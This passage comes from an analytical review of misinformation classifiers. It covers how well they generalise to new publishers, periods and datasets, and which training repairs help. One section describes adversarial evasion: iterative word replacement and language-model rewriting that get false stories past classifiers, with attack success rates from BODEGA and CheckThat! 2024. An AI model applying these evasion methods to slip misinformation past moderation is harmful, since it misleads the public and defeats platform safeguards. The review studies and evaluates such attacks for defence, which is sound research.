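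A test with four groups of articles would help resolve the dispute over time. The articles would come from familiar and new publishers, with each kind sampled in the training year and two years later. Misinfo-general already has the necessary articles. If time matters only because publishers come and go, classifiers should score about the same in both periods on familiar publishers, and likewise on new ones. If the news itself moves away from the training data, classifiers should score lower on both later groups. The existing publisher split tests only on the smallest publishers, so the new publishers in this test would have to match the familiar ones in size, as well as in political side and share of unreliable outlets.

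The effect of labelling rules is harder to isolate. One way is to have the same annotators label a few hundred items from each of two datasets twice, once under each set of rules. If the two sets of labels differ on 15 per cent of the items, a classifier that had learned the first set perfectly could reach only 85 per cent accuracy under the second. Any further loss would have to come from differences in the texts or from careless labelling in the original datasets.

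Misinfo-general also needs verdicts on individual articles. Fact-checkers could judge a random sample of perhaps 1,000 articles from familiar publishers and 1,000 from new ones, without seeing who published them. Researchers could then measure the performance loss on these articles twice, once against the publishers' ratings and once against the fact-checkers' verdicts. If the two losses rose and fell together across the splits, Verhoeven and colleagues' central assumption would hold, and their much larger dataset could substitute for article-level labels. If they didn't, the table of splits would show how well a model predicts outlets' reputations, and developers would have to measure the loss in detecting falsehood some other way.

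## How the classifiers hold up against text written to evade them

An author whose posts a platform keeps blocking can change the text until the classifier no longer flags it. By contrast, the new topics, periods and publishers in the studies so far had nothing to do with the classifier.

Such an author starts with an item x that scores above the threshold and looks for a version x* that keeps the message but scores below the threshold. Researchers call x* an adversarial example, a term that covers any item altered in a way that changes how the classifier labels it but not what it means.

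A classifier that rarely makes mistakes can still be easy to evade, because an author can keep rewording a false story until a version gets through. Suppose the classifier misses one in twenty rewordings, and that each version passes or fails independently. An author who tests 20 versions then has a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one through, compared with 5 per cent for an author who writes only one.

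### What an evader can change

The smallest changes are to characters and words. A misspelling or a synonym may hardly matter to a reader, but it changes the classifier's input.

Changes to tone and style affect the whole article. A writer can make a sensational story calmer, for example, or imitate a respected newspaper.

Other changes alter the facts of a story, such as who did what to whom, but not its style. The change may affect whether the story is true, but a classifier that relies on style will still give it the same label. Schuster and colleagues tested this weakness by reversing statements in newspaper articles.

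Some classifiers use replies or sharing patterns, so an evader can also leave the story unchanged and use fake accounts to reply to it or share it.

### The BODEGA benchmark

Early studies of evasion each used their own data, classifiers and attacks, so their results were hard to compare. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, introduced a common test called BODEGA. It has four tasks, with about 400 texts to attack in each:

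- Hyperpartisan news: whole articles, labelled by the political bias of their publisher.
- Propaganda: single sentences in which annotators did or did not find a propaganda technique.
- Fact-checking: claims paired with Wikipedia passages that support or refute them.
- Rumours: Twitter threads, including the replies, about six news events.

BODEGA tests classifiers of doubtful content in general, because only its fact-checking labels record whether a claim is false. Its other labels can apply to true content, such as an accurate hyperpartisan article or a rumour that turns out to be true.

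The attacks are programs that alter a text, send the new version to the classifier, see its score and try again. BODEGA gives each result a score with three factors:

BODEGA score = flip × meaning × characters

The flip factor is 1 if the classifier changed its verdict and 0 otherwise. The meaning factor comes from BLEURT, a model trained to rate from 0 to 1 how similar two sentences are in meaning. The character factor is 1 − d/L, where d is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other, and L is the length of the longer text.

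In an invented example, an attack changes 4 characters of an 80-character headline and the verdict flips. The character factor is 1 − 4/80 = 0.95. If BLEURT gives 0.80 for meaning, the score is 1 (for the flip) × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. The verdict on a second headline flips too, but with 0.60 for meaning and 0.90 for characters, it scores 0.54. The verdicts on two others do not flip, so they score 0. The attack's average is (0.76 + 0.54 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.325. An attack that flipped all four verdicts but garbled the headlines could have the same average, so the separate factors matter too.

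Przybyła and colleagues ran eight attacks on four classifiers. These are the results of the best attack on each task, averaged over the classifiers:

| Task | Verdicts flipped | Meaning | Characters | BODEGA score | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 90% | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 910 |
| Propaganda | 84% | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 887 |
| Fact-checking | 83% | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 153 |
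| Rumours | 62% | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 860 |

A query is one version of a text sent to the classifier. News articles were easy to attack because they repeat their message, so changing a minor sentence can flip the classifier's decision without changing the overall message. Rumour threads were the hardest, perhaps because each reply gives the classifier more information. BLEURT may also be less reliable on the irregular language of tweets.

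The researchers also read 80 successful examples from a strong attack on the weakest classifier, taking the 20 with the highest scores in each task. In 66 of them (82.5 per cent), the text kept enough of its meaning for the original label to still be correct. The other 14 included eight rumours and five fact-checking claims. In one of the claims, the attack changed "an American 1986 film" to "an American 1987 film" while the evidence still gave 1986. This made the claim false, so the classifier's new label was correct, but BODEGA counted the attack as a success. Since the 80 examples had the highest scores, such errors are probably more common among the rest.

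### Whether larger models are harder to fool

The four classifiers were a small recurrent network (BiLSTM), BERT, and two versions of Google's language model Gemma, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. All were trained on the labelled data. The figures below are the best BODEGA scores in targeted attacks, which try to get non-credible text past a classifier that has already caught it. Lower scores mean a more robust classifier.

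| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Propaganda | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Fact-checking | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The smallest network was the easiest to fool, but models larger than BERT were harder to fool than BERT only on hyperpartisan news. On fact-checking, the best attack scored 27 per cent higher against the larger Gemma than against BERT, although Gemma was more accurate on unaltered text (an F1 of 0.97 compared with 0.94).

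Przybyła and colleagues conclude that modern language models are often more vulnerable than smaller ones, but their results are mixed. When attacks could flip verdicts in either direction, the larger Gemma model was more robust than BERT on hyperpartisan news and propaganda, and about equal on rumours. The Gemma models also differed from BERT in more than size, because the team trained them with a method that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. The results can't be extrapolated to the much larger models of 2026, but they do show that higher accuracy on ordinary text doesn't always make a classifier more resistant to attack.

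### The 2024 CheckThat! competition

CheckThat!, an annual set of competitions on detecting misinformation, used BODEGA for Task 6 in 2024. The organisers added a fifth dataset, on COVID-19 misinformation, and asked teams to attack three classifiers. Teams could practise on the BiLSTM and BERT classifiers, but received the third, based on RoBERTa, only in the test phase.

*OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues, 2024), a paper by one of the entrants, gives separate results for each classifier. Averaged over the five datasets, one version of the team's attack flipped 89 per cent of BiLSTM's verdicts, 77 per cent of BERT's and 66 per cent of RoBERTa's. It needed about twice as many queries per text against RoBERTa as against BERT (some 990 compared with 490). RoBERTa was much harder to fool than BERT on propaganda and hyperpartisan news, but easier to fool on fact-checking.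 It isn't clear from the scores whether the differences came from the networks themselves or from how the organisers had trained them.

The flip rates also overstate how many texts an evader could have used. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024), people who evaluated the entries found that replacing individual words often changed the meaning of the whole phrase, and the automatic measures of meaning agreed poorly with their judgements. A high BODEGA score is therefore better evidence that a classifier is fragile than that a false message would keep its meaning after the attack.

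### Changing style and tone

Language models can rewrite a whole article fluently, avoiding many of the odd phrases that word replacement produces. SheepDog, a detector that Wu and colleagues published in 2024, was an early defence against such rewriting. They used language models to rewrite news in the style of other publishers, then fine-tuned RoBERTa on both the original and restyled articles so that style would be less useful for predicting the label.

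In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) tested SheepDog against changes in tone. They tested it on the most recent fifth of the articles in FakeNewsNet's political and celebrity collections (90 political and 1,584 celebrity stories, half of them fake). They instructed a language model to rewrite true stories to sound negative and fake ones to sound positive, without changing any facts.

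They also built a defence called AdSent. A language model rewrites every article in a neutral tone, both before training and before classification, and a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters classifies the result. They compared AdSent with the other detectors on a version of the test set with every article made neutral.

The scores are F1 averaged over the two classes. A dash means that there is no usable score for that combination.

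| Test articles | Ordinary fine-tuned encoder | SheepDog | AdSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political, original | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Political, true made negative and fake made positive | 0.60 | 0.78 | – |
| Political, all made neutral | – | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Celebrity, original | 0.74 | 0.77 | – |
| Celebrity, true made negative and fake made positive | 0.58 | 0.71 | – |
| Celebrity, all made neutral | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.78 |

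The first attack lowered the ordinary encoder's score by 22 points and SheepDog's by 11 on the political articles, and by 16 and 6 on the celebrity articles. Training on varied styles therefore removed about half of the loss on the political articles and more than half on the celebrity articles. But SheepDog did far worse than the ordinary encoder on neutral celebrity stories, so training against one kind of rewriting can make a detector more vulnerable to another.

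AdSent's high scores on neutral articles are weaker evidence than they seem, because it had trained on articles rewritten in the same way. A better test used four restyled versions of the political articles, created for the SheepDog paper. SheepDog lost 8 to 10 points on these, even though it was designed for such changes, while AdSent lost 2 to 6. There were only 90 articles, so AdSent's lead amounts to four or five of them. AdSent's language model is also much larger than SheepDog's RoBERTa, which may explain part of the lead.

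The rewriting may also have changed some facts. An expert compared 30 rewritten political articles with their originals, ten for each tone. All ten neutral versions kept the facts, but three of the ten negative ones did not, mostly because the rewriting had altered quotations. Some of the "true" stories in the first attack may therefore have become partly false. The neutral set may contain errors too, because finding none in ten articles is compatible with an error rate of up to about 26 per cent.

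The score of the SheepDog version trained on the political articles fell more when the dataset changed than when the tone did. It dropped 24 points, to 0.66, on another collection, LUN, compared with 7 to 11 points when the tone of the political articles changed. Making the LUN articles neutral lowered it by only another 7 points. Wan and colleagues' reversed-cue tests produced much larger drops from rewriting alone, but the researchers had paired each kind of rewriting with a label during training.

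### When a language model wrote the text

Language models also change the data even when nobody is trying to evade a classifier. Honest journalists may use them to edit or summarise, so a classifier that treats signs of machine writing as signs of falsehood will flag accurate stories.

In studies from 2023 and 2024, Su and colleagues found that many detectors tended to mark text from language models as fake whether or not it was true, and often failed to flag false stories written by people. Schuster and colleagues had warned of the underlying problem in 2019, when they showed that a detector could recognise machine-written text much more easily than false text.

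A classifier can learn this bias from the mix of articles in its training data. Suppose half of the training articles are false, and language models wrote 50 per cent of the false ones but only 10 per cent of the true ones. Five in six machine-written articles are then false, so machine writing helps the classifier identify false articles. If honest newsrooms later use language models for half of their stories too, only one in two machine-written articles is false, so machine writing no longer helps.

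Later results from Tahmasebi and colleagues, who were testing something else, offer some support for Su's finding. On the original political articles, SheepDog caught 88 per cent of the fake stories and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of the true ones. After a language model made all the articles neutral, it caught 98 per cent of the fake stories but flagged 31 per cent of the true ones. On the neutral celebrity articles, it caught 96 per cent of the fake stories and flagged 93 per cent of the true ones. The ordinary encoder also leaned towards labelling the neutral celebrity articles fake, flagging 45 per cent of the true ones.

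SheepDog's lower scores on neutral text therefore came from labelling real articles as fake. The rewriting would not have helped anyone get a false story past it, but it would have hurt an honest publisher who used a language model to tidy up an article. The neutral tone probably didn't cause these errors, because Tahmasebi and colleagues associate a neutral tone with real news. Some other trace of machine writing may be responsible. Testing this would require articles that the same language model had rewritten without changing the tone. Not all classifiers share this bias towards calling rewritten text fake, since prompted language models labelled most of the neutral fake articles as real.

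The mix of material that fact-checkers see is changing quickly. AI-generated false content now makes up nearly a quarter of what the British charity Full Fact checks, according to its *What's the harm?* (2026), published in October. Its earlier article, *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025), counted four checks with suspected AI involvement in November 2024 and at least 27 in October 2025, but cautioned that this was not a rigorous measurement.

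These figures cover all AI-generated content, including faked pictures and videos, so they do not measure how much machine-written text is in circulation. A text classifier can assess a faked video only from its caption or transcript, and the wording of either may be ordinary. Full Fact also chooses what to check, so the share of AI-generated content among its checks may not match the share on any platform.

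Separate evidence suggests that text is part of the change. The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news* cites a count of about 2,089 AI-generated "news" sites in 16 languages. It also describes a report by the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security on the false claims that followed the murders in Southport, England. Channel3Now, the website that first published a false name for the suspect, had been set up through a service that advertised AI-generated content as a source of passive income. The count of sites is only a rough guide because it doesn't measure how many articles they publish or how many of those are false.

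### How many attempts evasion takes

BODEGA arguably makes evasion too easy. A platform would notice an account that submitted 900 versions of the same article, and it would not normally show the account the classifier's numerical score. Przybyła and colleagues (2024) cite estimates that social media sites allow 10 to 100 posts a day. They therefore limited each attack to 50 queries per text, but still gave it access to the score.

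The table shows the share of BERT's classifications that changed. The figures without a limit come from Lewoniewski and colleagues, whose copies of BERT and the data may differ slightly. The older attack replaces individual words, while the newer one uses a language model to rephrase text.

| Task | Older attack, no limit | Older attack, 50 queries | Newer attack, 50 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 96% | 0% | 30% |
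| Fact-checking | 78% | 31% | 64% |
| Propaganda | 69% | 35% | 56% |
| Rumours | 43% | 5% | 17% |

On long news articles, the limit stopped the older attack completely, but the newer one still flipped almost a third of the verdicts. These tests count flips in both directions, so the share of non-credible articles that passed as credible may be higher or lower than that. Hiding the classifier's score should make evasion even harder, because an attacker who sees only "blocked" or "allowed" cannot tell whether a change has brought the text closer to passing.

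At a success rate of 30 per cent, an evader who needs one particular story to get through will usually fail. An operator with 100 interchangeable false stories, however, can publish the 30 or so that pass and drop the rest.

Query limits also don't stop rewriting that needs no feedback from the classifier. Tahmasebi and colleagues changed the tone of each article without consulting the detector, and the ordinary encoder still lost 22 points on political news. This loss overstates how much an evader would gain, because it comes partly from true stories made to sound negative, which an evader would have no reason to produce. An attacker who knows what data a platform trained on could also build a similar classifier and test any number of versions on it.

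### Whether evasion weakens the message

People who build classifiers hope that changing a false story to evade detection will also make it less effective. The human evaluations support this for word replacement, which often damages the meaning or leaves phrases that readers would find strange. Moderators may also notice the manipulation, so Przybyła and colleagues recommend using classifiers to decide what moderators read first rather than to make the final decision.

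An attack that rewrites text with language models distorts the meaning less than older attacks do. Two linguists compared pairs of texts, one altered by this newer attack and the other by whichever older attack had done best. Where they had a preference, they chose the newer version as closer to the original meaning in 64 to 75 per cent of cases, depending on the task. The comparison does not show whether the newer version fully preserved the meaning. On fact-checking claims, they more often found the older version natural. The language models also tended to replace crude or sensitive wording with euphemisms, which would weaken a message that relies on anger.

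A calmer message can still deceive people. Chen and Shu found that workers caught fewer false stories after ChatGPT had rewritten them in a serious style. But readers may believe a sober story without wanting to share it. If sensational titles make false stories spread, as Horne and Adalı's account suggests, a writer who drops them may get past the classifier but reach few people. None of these experiments measured evasion, belief and sharing for the same texts, so we don't know how much reach the writer would lose.

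### A test of whether defenders can keep up

Most of these studies attack a classifier that stays the same, but a platform can retrain its classifier after an attack, and the attackers can then adapt again. A test with several rounds of attack and retraining would be closer to real use. Researchers would start with stories they know to be true or false and have a language model edit some of the true ones, as an honest newsroom might. In each round, attackers would get perhaps 10 or 50 attempts per false story and would see only whether each attempt got past the classifier. Defenders would then retrain the classifier, using no more labels than a platform could collect in the time available.

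The main result would be the share of false stories caught at a fixed rate of false alarms, say 1 per cent of true stories. Without a fixed rate, a detector could look robust by flagging nearly everything, as SheepDog did on the neutral celebrity articles. The test would need to report the false-alarm rate for machine-edited true stories separately. An evasion would count only if human judges agreed that the new version still made the false claim. Other readers would report whether they believed the new version and would share it.

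Every round should include a kind of rewriting that the defenders have not practised on. The defenders would be keeping up if new kinds did less damage in later rounds, or if the attackers could get through only with versions that few people believed or shared. If new kinds did as much damage in the fifth round as in the first, retraining would only be protecting against attacks already seen. Recovery time also matters, because by the time a classifier catches a story a week late, most of its readers have already seen it.

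## Whether training methods can close the gap

Builders of misinformation classifiers attribute the losses on new data mainly to training, and they have proposed many ways to train better. To judge these repairs on a common scale, compare the gain with the loss it is meant to undo:

share of the gap closed = (score with the repair − ordinary score) / (in-domain score − ordinary score)

The share of the gap that a training method closes is 0 if the method does not change the score on unseen data and 1 if it raises that score to the in-domain level. The scores with and without the method must come from the same unseen data. In Dell'Oglio and colleagues' comparison, DeBERTa had a median F1 of 0.865 in-domain and 0.60 on datasets left out of training. A method that raised 0.60 to 0.70 would close 0.10/0.265, or 38 per cent, of that gap.

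### Hiding the domain from the classifier

Domain-adversarial training tries to remove whatever tells a model which event, topic or dataset an item belongs to. The network has three parts. An encoder turns the item into a list of numbers, a label classifier uses those numbers to predict whether the item is false, and a domain classifier uses them to predict where the item came from. The encoder and the label classifier try to minimise

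L = L_label − λ L_domain

where L_label and L_domain measure the errors of the two classifiers, and λ sets how much weight the domain gets. The minus sign rewards the encoder for making the domain hard to predict. Meanwhile, the domain classifier keeps learning to predict it as well as possible.

A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the domain classifier lets all three parts train together. It passes the encoder's output forward unchanged but multiplies the corrections from the domain classifier by −λ, so a correction that would have made the domain easier to recognise makes it harder.

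Suppose raising one of the encoder's weights lowers the label loss at a rate of 0.3 and the domain loss at a rate of 0.5. With λ = 1, raising the weight changes L at a rate of −0.3 + 0.5 = +0.2, so training lowers the weight and the encoder loses some evidence about the label. With λ = 0.03, the rate is −0.3 + 0.015 = −0.285, so training raises the weight even though this makes the domain easier to identify.

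EANN (event adversarial neural networks) applied this idea to posts with text and images in 2018, treating each news event as a domain. *MOMENTA* (Abdollahinejad, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026) uses gradient reversal in a much larger system for the same kind of post, with each dataset as a domain. It increases the strength of the reversal during training, so that the encoder learns the task before it has to remove information about which dataset an item came from. It also stores one average representation of the true items and one of the false items in each dataset, and pulls new items towards the average for their class across all datasets.

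MOMENTA's accuracy was between 90.5 and 96.5 per cent on four datasets, 0.3 to 1.7 points above the best earlier results. But the test items came from the same four datasets as the training items, and the team chose a separate decision threshold for each dataset using its validation items. The scores are therefore in-domain results and do not measure how much of the gap MOMENTA closes. The domain loss is one of eleven terms in the training objective, with a weight of 0.03, and the paper does not compare MOMENTA with a version that omits it. Abdollahinejad and colleagues call robustness on unseen platforms and languages an open question.

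The method assumes that a feature that doesn't distinguish the training domains from one another won't distinguish them from a new domain either. This assumption is weak with only four datasets, because all four may share a feature that a fifth lacks.

Hiding the domain can also do harm when domains contain different shares of false items. Suppose 90 per cent of the items in domain A are false, but only 10 per cent in domain B. If the encoder hides the domain perfectly, its outputs have the same distribution in both, so the label classifier flags the same share s of items in each as false. Its error rate is then at least 0.9 − s in A and at least s − 0.1 in B. These bounds add up to 0.8, so the average error rate across the two domains is at least 40 per cent. A model that labelled everything in A false and everything in B true, using only the domain, would be wrong 10 per cent of the time.

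The method also cannot help when the right answer depends on the domain. For example, some datasets label satire as false and others do not. Only the dataset's identity could show which rule applies, so a classifier that ignores it will be marked wrong on satire in some datasets. When the domains are time periods, the same problem arises with claims that stop being true, such as a statement that a footballer plays for a particular club.

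### Dividing the work among experts

A mixture of experts keeps the differences between domains and tries to use them. It contains several small networks, the experts, and a gate that decides how much each one counts. For item x, the combined output is

E(x) = g₁(x)E₁(x) + g₂(x)E₂(x) + … + g_K(x)E_K(x)

where E_k(x) is the output of expert k and the gate's weights g_k(x) add up to 1. MDFEND, from 2021, uses a representation of the item's domain to set the weights. As Dell'Oglio and colleagues point out, this works when the domains are known in advance but limits its use on new ones. MERMAID, from 2025, sets the weights from the content of the item instead. It can therefore process an item from a new domain, on the assumption that the new domain resembles some combination of the old ones.

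MERMAID's median F1 on left-out datasets was 0.645, which closes 17 per cent of DeBERTa's gap. It scored higher than DeBERTa on eight of the ten datasets, with the largest gains on the Notre-Dame fire (0.66 compared with 0.47) and PolitiFact (0.81 compared with 0.67). It scored lower on COVID-19 posts (0.48 compared with 0.60) and ISOT (0.76 compared with 0.83). If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11 per cent of the time. Dell'Oglio and colleagues also found no significant difference in their own test.

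This is still one of the fairer tests of whether a training method can close the gap. The left-out dataset contributed no training items, and MERMAID's settings came from its original paper rather than from a search on these ten datasets. The PolitiFact result is a weaker test than the others because the training data included LIAR, whose claims PolitiFact checked during the same years, so some of the same stories may appear in both.

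MERMAID did much worse than DeBERTa when both were trained on only 200 items from each dataset and tested on items from the same datasets. Its median F1 was 0.67, compared with 0.85 for DeBERTa. On the dataset about Islamic issues, MERMAID scored 0.25 and DeBERTa scored 0.94.

Dell'Oglio and colleagues attribute this to routing collapse, in which the gate sends nearly every item to the same expert. The gate must learn which items belong together while the experts are still learning to classify them. If one expert happens to do slightly better at first, the gate may send it more items, so it improves further while the others get little training data. With few items from each dataset, the gate has little opportunity to correct the imbalance.

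The team measured collapse in two ways. The gate's entropy for an item, −Σ g_k ln g_k, is 0 when one expert gets all the weight and ln K when all K experts get equal weight. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the experts' total weights divided by their mean. It is 0 when the totals are equal and √(K − 1) when one expert gets all the weight. If MERMAID had ten experts, one per dataset, the maximum entropy would be 2.30 and the maximum coefficient of variation would be 3.

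On FakeVsSatire, the entropy was 0.002 and the coefficient 2.998, so one expert handled practically every article. An ideal gate might also send a whole dataset to its own specialist, so this alone is not evidence of collapse. The pooled test set is more informative because it has 40 items from each dataset, which an ideal gate of that kind would spread evenly across the experts. The coefficient there was 2.42, which means that one of the ten experts had about 83 per cent of the weight if the other nine shared the rest equally. This also assumes that the team measured the coefficient on batches that mixed the datasets.

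More training data helped in some tests and hurt in others. In a separate experiment with six datasets, Dell'Oglio and colleagues increased the training items from 200 to 400 per dataset. MERMAID's F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.68 on celebrity gossip and from 0.52 to 0.82 on Islamic issues, but fell from 0.92 to 0.85 on ISOT and from 0.64 to 0.54 on the pooled test set. When they trained on 40 per cent of every dataset, about 28,600 items, MERMAID's median was 0.745 and DeBERTa's was 0.83. A platform that switched to MERMAID might therefore gain a little on unfamiliar material and lose more on familiar material.

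### Removing misleading cues

Developers can also target particular shortcuts. ENDEF, an entity-debiasing framework from 2022, is designed to reduce a classifier's reliance on the names of people, places and organisations. The main model takes the whole article as input, a second model takes only the names in it, and the two are trained together on their combined prediction. The names-only model can absorb connections such as "articles about Hillary Clinton are usually fake", which makes the main model less likely to learn them. After training, the system uses only the main model.

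ENDEF assumes that names are misleading and that the rest of the text is not. Even without names, a classifier can recognise the 2016 election from words such as "emails" and "server", or a publisher from its picture credits. ENDEF is meant to help with later news, where old names have new associations. It would help little on later articles from publishers seen in training, since misinfo-general's classifiers lost only a few points between neighbouring years.

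In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan and colleagues propose SMF, a method that targets writing style by using a language model to paraphrase the training items, summarise their facts and make their tone neutral. The method relies on these steps preserving the meaning while removing the misleading cues.

In Wan and colleagues' reversed-cue tests, three earlier detectors designed to resist misleading connections (CMTR, DISC and CATCH) did hardly better than plain BERT. The table gives their average accuracy on 16 datasets.

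| Cue that changed sides | BERT | CMTR | DISC | CATCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 76.9% | 78.4% | 78.2% |
| General rewriting | 17.3% | 22.9% | 14.9% | 16.9% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 9.1% | 10.7% | 8.9% | 17.0% |
| Formal or informal tone | 8.8% | 10.8% | 9.0% | 14.9% |
| Simple or complex words | 7.0% | 8.9% | 6.8% | 16.1% |

Wan and colleagues added SMF to five detectors and report consistent improvements against these cues on all 16 datasets. A detector that guessed at random would score about 50 per cent, so raising BERT's score from 17.3 to 50 per cent, a gain of 33 points, would show only that BERT had stopped following the cue. Its score would have to return to about 78 per cent to show that it had learned something better.

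SMF also trains detectors on much the same kinds of variation that they face in the test, namely paraphrasing by a language model and changes of sentiment. The test items also come from the same datasets as the training items. The results are therefore good evidence that SMF protects against the cues it was built for, but they don't show whether it helps with a new topic or publisher.

Builders who think sensational writing is a real sign of falsehood also have reason to hesitate before removing it. If they are right, neutral rewriting discards evidence that would have carried over to new data. SMF makes most sense for those who expect writers to change their tone, or who think the tone was an artifact of data collection.

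### More varied training data

Broader training data may reduce the need for special methods. When Verhoeven and colleagues trained on one publisher of each type, MCC was about 0.5 lower on new publishers. The gap shrank as they added a second and a third publisher of each type, and was only about 0.1 with misinfo-general's full training set.

Part of this improvement must come from a fall in the in-domain score. The MCC on new publishers was 0.37 with the full training set, so it can't have risen by 0.4 unless it started below chance. The in-domain score presumably fell because a handful of publishers are easier to recognise than hundreds. A greater variety of publishers therefore makes in-domain scores a better guide to performance on new publishers, as well as improving the classifiers.

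Another experiment by Verhoeven and colleagues suggests how variety helps. They trained the classifier for 2021 fifteen times, leaving each publisher out of five runs but always keeping similar publishers in the training data. For most publishers, leaving them out barely changed the classifier's average confidence in the correct label, apparently because it had learned enough from similar outlets. The main exceptions were large outlets rated reliable, both sensationalist ones such as *The Sun* and highly reputable ones such as the BBC.

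Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi (2026), in *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias*, tested whether this kind of data helps with other datasets. Their paper appeared in the student workshop of EACL, a computational linguistics conference. They trained BERT on one of three smaller datasets (the Kaggle competition set, FakeNewsNet or ISOT) and tested it on all three. They then added 407,970 articles from NELA's 2019 collection to the training data in two ways.

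One way was to copy each publisher's rating to its articles and train on those labels. The other was to ignore the ratings and use virtual adversarial training (VAT), a semi-supervised method that learns from both labelled and unlabelled data. For each article, VAT finds the small change to the model's numerical input that would alter the prediction most. It then trains the model to give nearly the same prediction with and without that change. This pushes the boundary between "real" and "fake" away from areas with many articles.

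| Training data | Average F1 on the same dataset | Average F1 on the other two datasets |
|---|---|---|
| One small dataset | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| The same, plus NELA with publisher labels | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| The same, plus NELA without labels (VAT) | 0.81 | 0.45 |

Publisher labels raised the cross-dataset average by 27 points, closing 80 per cent of the gap. Virtual adversarial training (VAT) improved in-domain results slightly but lowered the cross-dataset average by about one point. Kishi and colleagues suggest that VAT spreads the biases of the small labelled dataset through the unlabelled articles. This is plausible, since VAT smooths the classifier's decision boundary without adding evidence about where it should be.

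The 27-point gain came from replacing a narrow training set with a broad one. BERT trained on NELA alone averaged 0.74 on the three small datasets, so adding labels from a small dataset did not improve performance on other datasets.

Some of the publishers in the test datasets were probably in the training data too. Reuters, the source of ISOT's real articles, is also in the NELA collections, and Kishi and colleagues do not report removing publishers that appear in both. A model that had learned to label Reuters articles reliable would do well on ISOT without learning anything new about falsehood. The NELA-trained model scored 0.96 on ISOT, but only 0.67 on the Kaggle set and 0.60 on FakeNewsNet, which is mostly about entertainment. Its accuracy on FakeNewsNet was 64 per cent, lower than the 75 per cent it would have achieved by labelling every article real.

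The ordinary scores were also unusually low, partly because some models labelled almost every article the same way. BERT trained on ISOT had an accuracy of 0.548 and an F1 of 0.354 on the Kaggle set, exactly the scores of a model that always predicts the more common class. Such a model may still rank false articles above true ones, and if so, a new threshold would have recovered some of the 27 points. Kishi and colleagues report no ranking measure that could show whether it does.

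### Fresher training data

If classifiers lose performance because the news changes, retraining on recent articles should help, and the yearly scores on misinfo-general suggest a modest benefit. On 2022 articles, retraining raised the MCC of a two-year-old classifier by 0.01 and that of a four-year-old one by 0.09. However, the classifier trained on 2020 articles also did better on 2019 articles than the one trained on 2019 articles, so something besides recency, perhaps a wider range of publishers, made the 2020 collection better training data.

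Kishi and colleagues found a larger loss over one year. BERT trained on NELA's 2019 collection had an F1 of 0.79 on held-out articles from 2019 and 0.61 on the 2020 collection. But between the two collections, the number of outlets grew from 261 to 519, and the share of articles labelled fake rose from 22 to 52 per cent. Retraining would help with the new outlets only after somebody had rated them.

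Forecasting methods try to prepare a classifier for news that hasn't appeared yet. A simple version predicts how common each topic will be and gives the old articles on that topic a weight of

w = forecast share of the topic / its share in the training data

If hurricanes make up 5 per cent of the training articles but the developer expects 20 per cent next autumn, each hurricane article counts four times as much in training. This weighting suits topics that return, such as storms and elections. It doesn't help with a topic that has no past articles, such as COVID-19 in 2019, and it can't correct for changes in labels or facts.

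Researchers have also tried active learning, in which the model selects items for people to label, and meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt from a few examples. Verhoeven and colleagues think nobody has tested such methods enough on large and varied data.

### How the gains compare with the gap

The repairs tested on other datasets closed between none and 80 per cent of the gap. For comparison, the last row of the table shows what DeBERTa achieved with no special method but with 200 labelled items from each dataset. The top and bottom rows give medians and the middle two give averages.

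| Repair | Test data | Ordinary F1 | F1 with repair | In-domain F1 | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MERMAID | A dataset left out of training | 0.60 | 0.645 | 0.865 | 17% |
| NELA articles with publisher labels | Other datasets, probably with some familiar publishers | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 80% |
| NELA articles without labels (VAT) | The same | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.80 | None |
| 200 labelled items per dataset | Other items from the same datasets | 0.535 | 0.85 | 0.865 | 95% |

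Both large gains depended on training data that resembled the test data. Such data are scarce in the first days of an event and for little-known sites, the cases where a classifier would be most useful.

### The result that builders need

To show that better training can close the gap, a method would have to close most of it on several datasets that nobody had used to design the method. Researchers would remove from the training data every publisher and story that also appears in the test data. They would choose the settings and decision threshold by holding out one training dataset at a time, without looking at the target data. They would compare the method with an ordinary DeBERTa trained on exactly the same articles, because otherwise a gain from better data could be mistaken for a gain from a better method. They would also measure ROC-AUC to check whether the method had improved the ranking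 or only shifted the scores.

The number of datasets also limits how small a gain researchers can reliably detect. MERMAID's lead over DeBERTa on the ten left-out datasets averaged 3.8 points, with a standard error of about 2.9 points. With that much variation, researchers would need about 45 datasets for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true 3.8-point gain. Ten datasets would be enough to detect a gain of about 13 points, which would close half of DeBERTa's gap.

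If a gain that large remained after removing publishers that appear in both the training and test data, the classifiers would have learned something about false news that applies to unfamiliar sources, as their builders have long claimed. If the gain disappeared, critics of how these classifiers are evaluated would be right that broader training had mainly given them more publishers to recognise.

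## Whether large language models avoid the problem

The repairs that helped most needed labelled data resembling the test data. A prompted language model needs no labelled news for training, so it can't learn that a Reuters dateline means "true" in one particular dataset. But its general training may have taught it to treat a sensational tone as a sign of falsehood, or may have included published fact-checks of the test stories.

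### Steady scores on ten datasets

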